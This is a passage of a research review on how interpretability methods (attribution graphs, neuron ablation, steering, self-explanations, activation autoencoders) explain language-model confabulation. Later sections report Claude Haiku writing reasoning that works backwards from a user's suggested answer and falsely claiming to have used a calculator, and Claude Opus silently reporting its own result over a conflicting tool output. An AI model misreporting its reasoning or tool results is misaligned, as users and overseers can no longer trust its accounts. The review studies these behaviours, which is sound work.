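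It does not explain why Haiku chose the ImageNet paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model made a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is well known in that field. This is plausible and resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues described, but the published case gives no graph for the title. A researcher could test this explanation by tracing back from the first token of the title and checking whether suppressing the deep-learning features changes which paper Haiku names.

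It is also unclear whether Haiku lacked the right answer or failed to retrieve it. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as not knowing the answer, but they don't report asking it for Karpathy's papers in other ways. Simhi and colleagues used varied prompts to separate ignorance from error. If Haiku can name one of Karpathy's papers under another prompt, making it decline would withhold knowledge it has.

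Batkin's case also shows the gap between recognising a name and knowing a fact. Steering made Haiku name a sport, but the known-answer features don't favour chess over tennis. That choice must come from other parts of the computation, such as those that reflect how common each sport is in similar sentences.

Some internal signals concern the answer rather than the name. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an earlier model, Gemma 2B, had answered rather than declined, and searched for features that differed between correct and incorrect answers. The most predictive feature, measured just before the answer began, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A model can therefore answer even when a feature linked to uncertainty is active, though this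 feature predicts errors only weakly.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) separates signals of refusal from signals of correctness in a Llama model that declined 63 per cent of the questions in PopQA. A probe on the model's hidden states beat prediction from the prompt's text by 24.9 percentage points. The advantage was still 20.8 points when the researchers removed the refusals and left only correct and incorrect answers, so most of it came from something other than the model's tendency to decline.

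### The same choice in other models

Haiku's default of declining may be specific to how Anthropic trained it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests how well models recognise people's names. Some models declined more often when a name was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography. On PopQA, a Qwen3 model declined to answer only 1.7 per cent of questions.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They mixed answerable questions with ones that have no settled answer or that lack a necessary passage. For each prompt $x$, they compared the logits $z_t$ of the possible first tokens:

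$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal C}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal A}z_t(x).$$

The set $\mathcal A$ contains tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, and $\mathcal C$ contains all other tokens. A positive margin favours answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases, so whether it answers or declines is usually settled before the first word.

The margin is a sum of contributions from every attention head and feed-forward layer, so the researchers could follow it through the network. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether or not the model went on to decline. After that, they shifted towards abstention on the prompts that ended in a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the signal to abstain comes too late and is too weak.

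This seems to be the reverse of Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition has to override it. But the two methods measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues count only what each component adds directly to the output logits. If an early component contributes to the refusal by activating a later "can't answer" component, that contribution isn't counted, so the signal could begin much earlier than it appears to. The questions also differ, since recognising a name doesn't help when a passage is missing.

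To find which components matter most, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open or close every gate. They labelled components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting" and those whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting". The two groups together made up a median of 5.2 per cent of each model's components.

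The labels may be wrong. A component that pushes towards abstention only when a question is unanswerable serves the training goal, so its gate should stay open, and the method would label it "commitment-promoting". This may explain why removing the components with that label made the models answer more often. Of all decisions, 31.7 per cent changed from declining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent changed the other way. Nguyen and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to the models losing the ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

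Results from other tests fit the labels better. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of up to three raised the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 30 to 42 per cent, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones lowered it to 20 per cent. Removing the commitment-promoting components reduced the margin's AUROC for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components.

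A small classifier trained on the contributions of all these components reached an average AUROC of 0.86 on the same task. The margin alone scored 0.78 and a classifier trained on random components scored 0.76. At least for unanswerable questions, the model holds information that its first-token logits don't fully reflect before it answers. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which would exclude the Karpathy case.

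A signal that identifies invented names does not necessarily lead to refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones but lowered the logits of tokens that begin a refusal. When the prompt asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the hidden state at layer 25 pointed mostly towards repeating the start of the name, "Nor". Steering along the best detecting direction would therefore have made fabrication more likely. In Gemma, by contrast, the unknown-entity feature detected unfamiliar names and also promoted refusal, so each model needs its own causal test.

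### Automating the graphs

Measuring how often misplaced familiarity causes errors would require graphs for hundreds of false answers. Reading one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, and several groups have tried to automate this.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build graphs for Llama 3.1 8B from its neurons, without training a transcoder. They give each neuron input scores for how much it depends on each prompt token and output scores for how much it promotes each output token, and then group neurons with similar scores. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's scores from the description. On questions like the one about Dallas, the predicted and actual output scores had an average correlation of 0.81 for model-written descriptions and 0.65 for human-written ones. The two kinds of description did equally well on input scores. Like the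 graphs for Haiku, ADAG's graphs do not show what determines where an attention head attends.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini reads descriptions of the features and sorts them into groups. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing that group in Gemma 2 2B lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised that probability, even on questions the model had initially got wrong. Labeling a small graph costs about five cents, and labeling one with around 585 features costs about 60 cents. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the computation.

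The capitals test is an easy case because researchers already knew which intermediate step to look for. In a more open search, Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of completions from Wikipedia, had a model select ten for review, and found two of those interesting. Neither group has applied its method to a large set of confabulations, so it is still unclear how common the Karpathy pattern is. The effort of reading graphs is no longer the main obstacle to finding out. A harder problem is that the graphs may omit the part of the computation that matters.

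Anthropic has since made complete maps of this kind a lower priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully through their components and the interactions between them, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues. Nanda and his co-author Senthooran Rajamanoharan had also worked on the Gemma study. These changes make a complete account of a single false answer less likely to come from either team soon, but they are not evidence against the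 circuits found in Gemma or Haiku.

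## Intervening on neurons and directions

Researchers can also intervene on a model without first building an attribution graph. They choose neurons or directions that predict false answers, change them and record what the model does. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### What an intervention can show

Removing a component tests whether the model's false answers depend on it. If they stop, the component was necessary for them under those conditions. If they continue, the component may have played no part, or other components may carry the same information.

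Activating a component tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour. When researchers activated Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-answer features, the model named a sport for Michael Batkin, a person unknown to it. Activating these features can therefore cause a fabrication, but they may not cause every fabrication the model produces without intervention.

Both tests need a control to show whether the chosen neurons or direction matter more than others, because any damage to a network can change its answers. The control is usually the same change applied to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers, or to a random direction of the same length.

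It also matters which outcome changed. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and each of three interventions halves the number of false answers:

| | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 35 | 20 | 45 |

Intervention A turned 20 false answers into correct ones, and B turned 20 into abstentions. C did the same as B but also turned 15 correct answers into abstentions. All three reduced the rate of false answers equally. If only corrections are counted, A fixed half the errors and B and C fixed none.

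A model can replace a wrong answer with the right one only if it has stored the right answer or happens to guess it. It can abstain in either case, and abstaining is the only possible improvement when the question is about an invented disease.

### A few neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual feed-forward neurons associated with hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They then scored every neuron's contribution at each token. If neuron $j$ has activation $z_j$ and adds the vector $z_jd_j$ to the residual stream, its score is

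$$c_j=\frac{\lVert z_jd_j\rVert}{\lVert\sum_k z_kd_k\rVert},$$

the length of its own vector divided by the length of the layer's whole output. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 scores 0.02. The score ignores the vector's direction, so a neuron can score highly without affecting which answer the model gives.

The researchers averaged each neuron's scores over the tokens that contained the answer, such as a name, and separately over the rest of the response. They trained a logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. This should exclude neurons that respond to any name or to ordinary text. To keep the classifier small, they added a penalty to its loss,

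$$\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons.

H-Neurons made up between 0.001 and 0.035 per cent of the neurons in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about nine of 459,000 neurons. The table shows how often classifiers using H-Neurons correctly labelled a new response as false or faithful, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

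| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

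Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did not beat them on invented entities, and did worse than guessing. Of the three settings, invented entities is the closest to pure confabulation. The high scores in that setting also need careful interpretation, because the only faithful response to a question about an invented drug is to decline. The classifier was probably separating fabrications from refusals, and in Mistral 7B it did so 81 per cent of the time even with random neurons.

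The same classifiers also worked on the base models, before any training as assistants, so the signal appears during pretraining. This fits the statistical argument that imitating text already leads a model to guess.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

To find out what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model ran. At 0 the neurons are off, and at 3 they are three times as active as usual. Four tests measured the effect:

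| Test | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers |
| FaithEval | Adopting a false claim from a supplied passage |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it |
| Jailbreak | Carrying out a harmful instruction |

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

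The four tests mostly measure something other than factual error. A model that explains how to make a weapon may give accurate instructions. On FaithEval, the passage supports the compliant answer, so a change that lowers compliance would make the model less faithful to its documents. Only FalseQA comes close to measuring confabulation, since a model that accepts the premise about feathers has to make up the details.

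The scaling tests also lack a control. Gao and colleagues compare H-Neurons with random neurons only for detection, so tripling some other set of neurons might have had at least as much effect. They acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying H-Neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

### Do the neurons transfer?

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on each of six subjects and tested each one on all six. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC averaged 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

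The choice of datasets weakens this conclusion, because only one of the six, TriviaQA, requires the model to state facts in its own words. The others include classifying financial news as positive or negative, judging whether an action is morally wrong, and detecting security flaws in code. A model that labels a neutral sentence "positive" has made a mistake, but it has hardly fabricated anything.

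Differences in answer format could explain much of the pattern. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but both tests are multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have picked up something about choosing between options. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign of opposed mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that the model's errors were mostly "yes" on one task and mostly "no" on the other, and that the neurons' activity depended on which word the model answered with.

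Transfer between sets of factual questions seems better, though uneven. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions people had typed into a search engine. One trained on the biomedical questions scored only 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two sets.

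Cavus and colleagues also found that the search does not identify a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 H-Neurons selected in three searches, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. This happens because the classifier is penalised for the absolute size of its weights. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together. A weight of 1 on either neuron incurs the same penalty as 0.5 on each, since $|0.5|+|0.5|=1$, so small variations in the data determine which one is selected. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight between them, because $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, which is less than $1^2$. When Cavus and colleagues switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons.

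### Switching the neurons off

If H-Neurons cause false answers, switching them off should reduce false answers. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this on 200 new questions per subject in three models. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.0019, a net increase of about seven wrong answers in 3,600 (p = 0.316). Tripling their activity changed the error rate by 0.0006. Intervening on random neurons had no measurable effect.

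Cavus and colleagues found that switching off H-Neurons slightly lowered accuracy, the opposite of the expected effect. In Gemma 3 4B, switching off nine lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. In MedGemma, a medical version of the same model, switching off seven lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. They take these results as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role, because both drops are statistically significant.

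The comparison with random neurons is less favourable. In Gemma, switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, a drop more than half as large as the one from the H-Neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy to 50.4 per cent, a change twice the size of the H-Neurons' effect. The significance tests compare the model without its H-Neurons only with the unaltered model, so they don't establish that these neurons matter more than others. Cavus and colleagues also grade refusals as incorrect, so their accuracy figure would not show whether switching off the neurons had turned false answers into admissions of ignorance.

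These results rule out the simple explanation that a handful of neurons produces hallucinations and that switching them off prevents them. The neurons may still be relevant, because when many neurons carry the same information, removing nine of them may leave the computation almost intact.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar negative result on medical questions. In four models, neurons that predicted errors were barely better targets for steering than random ones, and stronger steering did not help. Steering the selected neurons changed the models' outputs by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of 16 separate comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, although some involved fewer than 50 wrong answers.

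Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that a signal can be easy to read and still be useless for control. Their detection scores, which range from 0.77 to 0.86, may not reflect a signal of error, because they pooled four question sets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got 75 per cent of the questions wrong on one set and 7 per cent on another. A detector that recognised only which set a question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.76 on that model, close to the published 0.767. When they trained and tested detectors on one set at a time, the detectors for this model scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on the two largest sets. If they chose the neurons from the pooled data, many of those neurons may distinguish exam questions from questions about research abstracts, and steering them would be unlikely to make answers more accurate.

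### Neurons and invented citations

The most encouraging results for neuron-level control come from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked nine models for academic references on 50 topics in computer science and checked about 108,000 of them against a bibliographic database and the web. Authors' names were usually the least reliable part of a reference. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model named the authors correctly in more than 14 per cent of them.

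For Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers searched separately for neurons that predicted errors in each part of a reference. To avoid arbitrary choices between correlated neurons, they combined both kinds of penalty, repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60 per cent of the runs. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per part, out of 1.77 million. They then generated new references with those neurons off, or at four times their normal activity. These are the percentages of references in which the targeted part was correct:

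| Part | Unaltered | Neurons off | Neurons at four times | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

(A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication, and the venue is its journal or conference.)

Amplification clearly does harm, and the harm extends beyond the targeted part of the reference. With the title neurons at four times their normal activity, the model got no authors right and only 2.4 per cent of DOIs. No random neurons were amplified for comparison. The result may therefore show that these neurons matter for recalling references in general, and that the model recalls badly when they are far outside their normal range.

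The evidence that suppression helps is much weaker. Chen and colleagues write that it improves performance across fields, but accuracy for years and venues fell. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so the gains for titles and authors amount to about six references each. Gains this small could plausibly be noise, because amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold also raised author accuracy to 23.7 per cent, the same level as switching off the author neurons.

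The random control seems to support their case because it lowered accuracy on all five parts, but it may make suppression look more specific than it is. Removing a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered accuracy on titles by 16 points. That drop is unexplained and hard to reconcile with Vaddi and Vaddi's measurements, in which random neurons had almost no effect on error rates. Even against this control, the advantage of suppression was not significant (p = 0.062).

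A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model corrected a reference. The prompt asks for papers on a topic, so the altered model could score higher by naming different, more famous papers, which are easier to recall. The required format has five fields and gives the model no obvious way to decline.

### Steering towards the right answer

Intervening on single neurons may be the wrong approach if the signal is spread over many of them, but a direction in the residual stream can combine them all. Roy and colleagues, whose probes gave a modest early warning of errors on TriviaQA, tested whether they could use the same signal to correct those errors.

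For each of their seven models, they computed the difference between the average hidden state before false answers and the average before correct ones. They added a multiple of this direction once, just before the first token of the answer, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, from minus three to plus three standard deviations, and no false answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Steering at the final layer instead made no difference.

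Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish. The direction may only accompany errors, as the rarity of a name does, without helping to cause them. Or the intervention may have been too crude. It changed one layer at one position, so the model could have recovered its original answer in later layers or at later tokens.

A third possibility is that the steering had little or no effect on the models' output. The seven models gave about 2,400 false answers in total, so trying each at six steering strengths made roughly 14,600 attempts. If steering had changed many answers, some should have become correct by chance, but none did. Roy and colleagues also report no corrected answers when they sampled tokens at random, although some wrong answers should then come out right on a second try even without steering. They do not report how many answers changed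 in any way, so their result is weak evidence about whether the direction has a causal role.

Even a perfectly effective push along one direction would be an unlikely way to correct facts. Suppose the push comes at the final layer, and ignore the rescaling that follows it. The logits are $z=Uh$, where $h$ is the hidden state and each row of the matrix $U$ belongs to one token. Adding $\alpha v$ gives

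$$z'=U(h+\alpha v)=z+\alpha Uv.$$

The added term is the same for every question. If it raises the score of "Honolulu" relative to "Chicago" when the question is where Barack Obama was born, it does so by the same amount when the question is where he taught law. It can correct an answer only when the right token scores slightly below the wrong one and the term raises its score relative to the wrong one.

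The same vector could do more at an earlier layer, because later layers respond to it differently for each question. In Gemma, for instance, steering along the known-entity feature increased attention to a name, which could help the model retrieve a fact it has learned. Models sometimes fail to retrieve such facts, as Llama 3.1 8B did with Greenland's national animal, but Roy and colleagues did not separate these errors from errors on questions a model could never answer. Many of the false answers in their study came from small, old models such as GPT-2, which had probably never learned most of the answers.

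### Steering whether the model answers

Steering a model between answering and declining is much easier than steering it to the correct answer, because the two outcomes are the same for every question and one direction can serve for all of them. The failure to correct answers therefore does not contradict the studies in which steering made Llama 3 or Gemma deny knowing an invented name. Roy and colleagues counted only corrections, so a switch from a false answer to "I don't know" would have scored zero. Six of their seven models also had no training as assistants, and such models seldom decline.

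Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, derived a direction from 64 pairs of questions that differ only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. They averaged Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the end of the questions, separately for real and invented names, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model decline to answer more often, and subtracting it made it decline less often. Random directions had no effect. A direction computed from two unrelated collections of questions worked less well, probably because it also reflected other differences between the collections.

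They did the same for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, and found that the three directions overlap. The cosine similarity between the directions for missing knowledge and for harmful requests was 0.19, which is small but about ten times what is typical for two random directions in 2,560 dimensions. In one example, they subtracted the harmful-request direction while the model processed a question about who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The unaltered model did not identify the character and asked for clarification. The steered model named Emily Lacey, whom Itai and colleagues describe as a fictional actress.

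This shows that weakening a general tendency to decline can be enough to produce a fabrication. It also somewhat supports the link Gao and colleagues proposed between hallucination and compliance, with the advantage of a control. It does not explain where the name Emily Lacey came from, since the direction cannot have supplied it.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered confidence instead of familiarity. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. They built the steering direction from 25 questions the model had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and steering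 towards low confidence made it abstain more.

The pushes were at most 6 per cent of the length of the hidden state, far smaller than the ones that made Gemma 2 refuse, so the effect is less likely to come from forcing the model into an unnatural state. But Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option. Their direction may partly encode a preference for the option labelled 5, in which case steering would change the choice without acting through any estimate of confidence.

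A change in how often a model abstains doesn't show that it abstains on the right questions. Itai and colleagues' judge recorded only whether the model declined, not whether its other answers were correct. Adding the missing-knowledge direction also made Qwen3-4B decline more questions about real entities, some of which it could presumably have answered. The intervention resembles C in the constructed example in this respect, since C reduced false answers partly by making the model answer less often.

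## Explanations in words

Probes, attributions and interventions produce numbers that a researcher still has to interpret. An explanation in words, such as "I named that paper because he works on deep learning", would be easier to use if it were true. Researchers can get one by asking the model to explain its answer, or by training another model to translate the first model's hidden states into text. Either way, a language model writes the explanation, so it may itself be a confabulation.

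### Asking the model

Because a general reason for an answer is hard to check, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations with testable predictions. In one example, Llama 2 70B rejected an applicant for a senior software job. The researchers asked the model for a CV edit of five words or less that would change its answer, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. When they gave the edited CV to the model in a new session, it accepted the applicant, so the explanation passed the test.

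The researchers also asked each model to list the words it needed to reach its answer, or to black them out. An explanation passed if the model, in a new session, answered "unknown" when given the text without those words. The session has to be new because a model that can see its earlier explanation may simply answer in line with it.

The researchers tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice reading questions, and pairs of texts where one may imply the other. Which explanations passed depended on the task and the model. Llama 2 70B's edits passed only for film reviews, while its word lists passed only for one set of reading questions and the pairs of texts. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B.

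These models are old, and the study included only correct answers, so it doesn't show how well a model explains a false one. Madsen and colleagues dropped the incorrect answers because an edit to a review the model has misjudged can seem to work without changing anything that matters. A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone can reverse a film review by replacing "excellent" with "awful", without knowing how Llama 2 works. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass by imitating human behaviour in both sessions.

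### Edits that should change the answer

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the edit test on seven newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each answer they chose a different target and asked the model to change the input so that it would give that target instead. These are the percentages of edits that worked for five of the models:

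| Model | Film reviews | Income above $50,000? | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 67 | 13 | 61 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98 | 53 | 0 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 100 | 6 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92 | 34 | 3 | 54 |

In one arithmetic problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then adds enough gummy worms to double the total. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered that the box weighs 16 pounds. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer became 25, it raised the first weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22, instead of the 3.5 pounds needed. It then answered 26 to the new problem.

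The low arithmetic scores are weak evidence about whether models misdescribe themselves. To write a problem with a chosen answer, the models had to calculate backwards, and they then had to solve the new problem without writing out any steps, so even a perfect edit failed if the model miscalculated. The last column is more informative. Mistral Small gave the target number 86 per cent of the time with the earlier conversation still visible, but never in a new session. It may just have repeated the number the researchers had asked for. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also treats a separate session as essential.

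In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, larger models tend to produce working edits more often than smaller ones, although the researchers write the opposite. The larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons within a model family and the smaller in 5, with one tie. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models write more faithful edits. In that study, a prompt that guided models with rationales made their edits smaller and closer to human judgements of what mattered, but less faithful.

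None of the tasks in the 2025 comparison involves recalling a fact about a named person or thing. To use the test on a confabulation, a researcher could take Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper and ask the model for the smallest change to the question that would make it decline. The answer "Replace his name with Josh Batson" would pass, because Haiku did decline that question. But a person who had never examined the model could make the same guess. The test can confirm that the answer depends on the name, but not that the model has any access to the reason.

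### Reasoning steps the model did not carry out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Haiku. The problem was to find the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

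The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing those features moved the cosine value away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a reader who knew roughly what to expect might not notice that 0.8 was invented.

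Haiku confabulated when it made up a number in place of a calculation it couldn't do. When the user didn't suggest an answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it doesn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one. But when the problem involved the square root of 0.64, Haiku did compute the root of 64, and it kept the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Written reasoning can be accurate or invented, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

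The researchers chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, and their graphs do not show why Haiku attended to the suggestion. But similar behaviour occurs on more ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "Yes" to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and "Yes" again when the films were swapped. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes on hidden states just before the reasoning began and found that models had often settled on an answer by then. Reasoning written after that point may still be sound, but we can't assume it produced the answer.

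### Translating hidden states into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method for describing a model's hidden states in words without asking the model for its reasons. The method uses two language models, both trained from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one hidden state, inserted where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the hidden state from this description alone.

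If $h$ is the hidden state, scaled to length 1, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely when they lead to a smaller reconstruction error. To score the reconstructions, the researchers divide the average error by the error from always guessing the mean hidden state, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. The autoencoders they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

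This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a text. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating another model's guesses about internal processing, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

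One of several ways the researchers checked the descriptions was to edit one and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

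A second edit gives better evidence. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. The edited words do not name any number, so the steering can't have worked just by promoting a word from the description.

The descriptions also helped explain a false report. The researchers gave Opus a calculation whose answer is 491 and rigged its tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

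The descriptions generally agreed with features from sparse autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right about the text's theme more often than about specific details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading descriptions for their themes and being sceptical of individual factual claims.

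Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the statements in the autoencoders' descriptions. In an example from Qwen, the source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the subject was a real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

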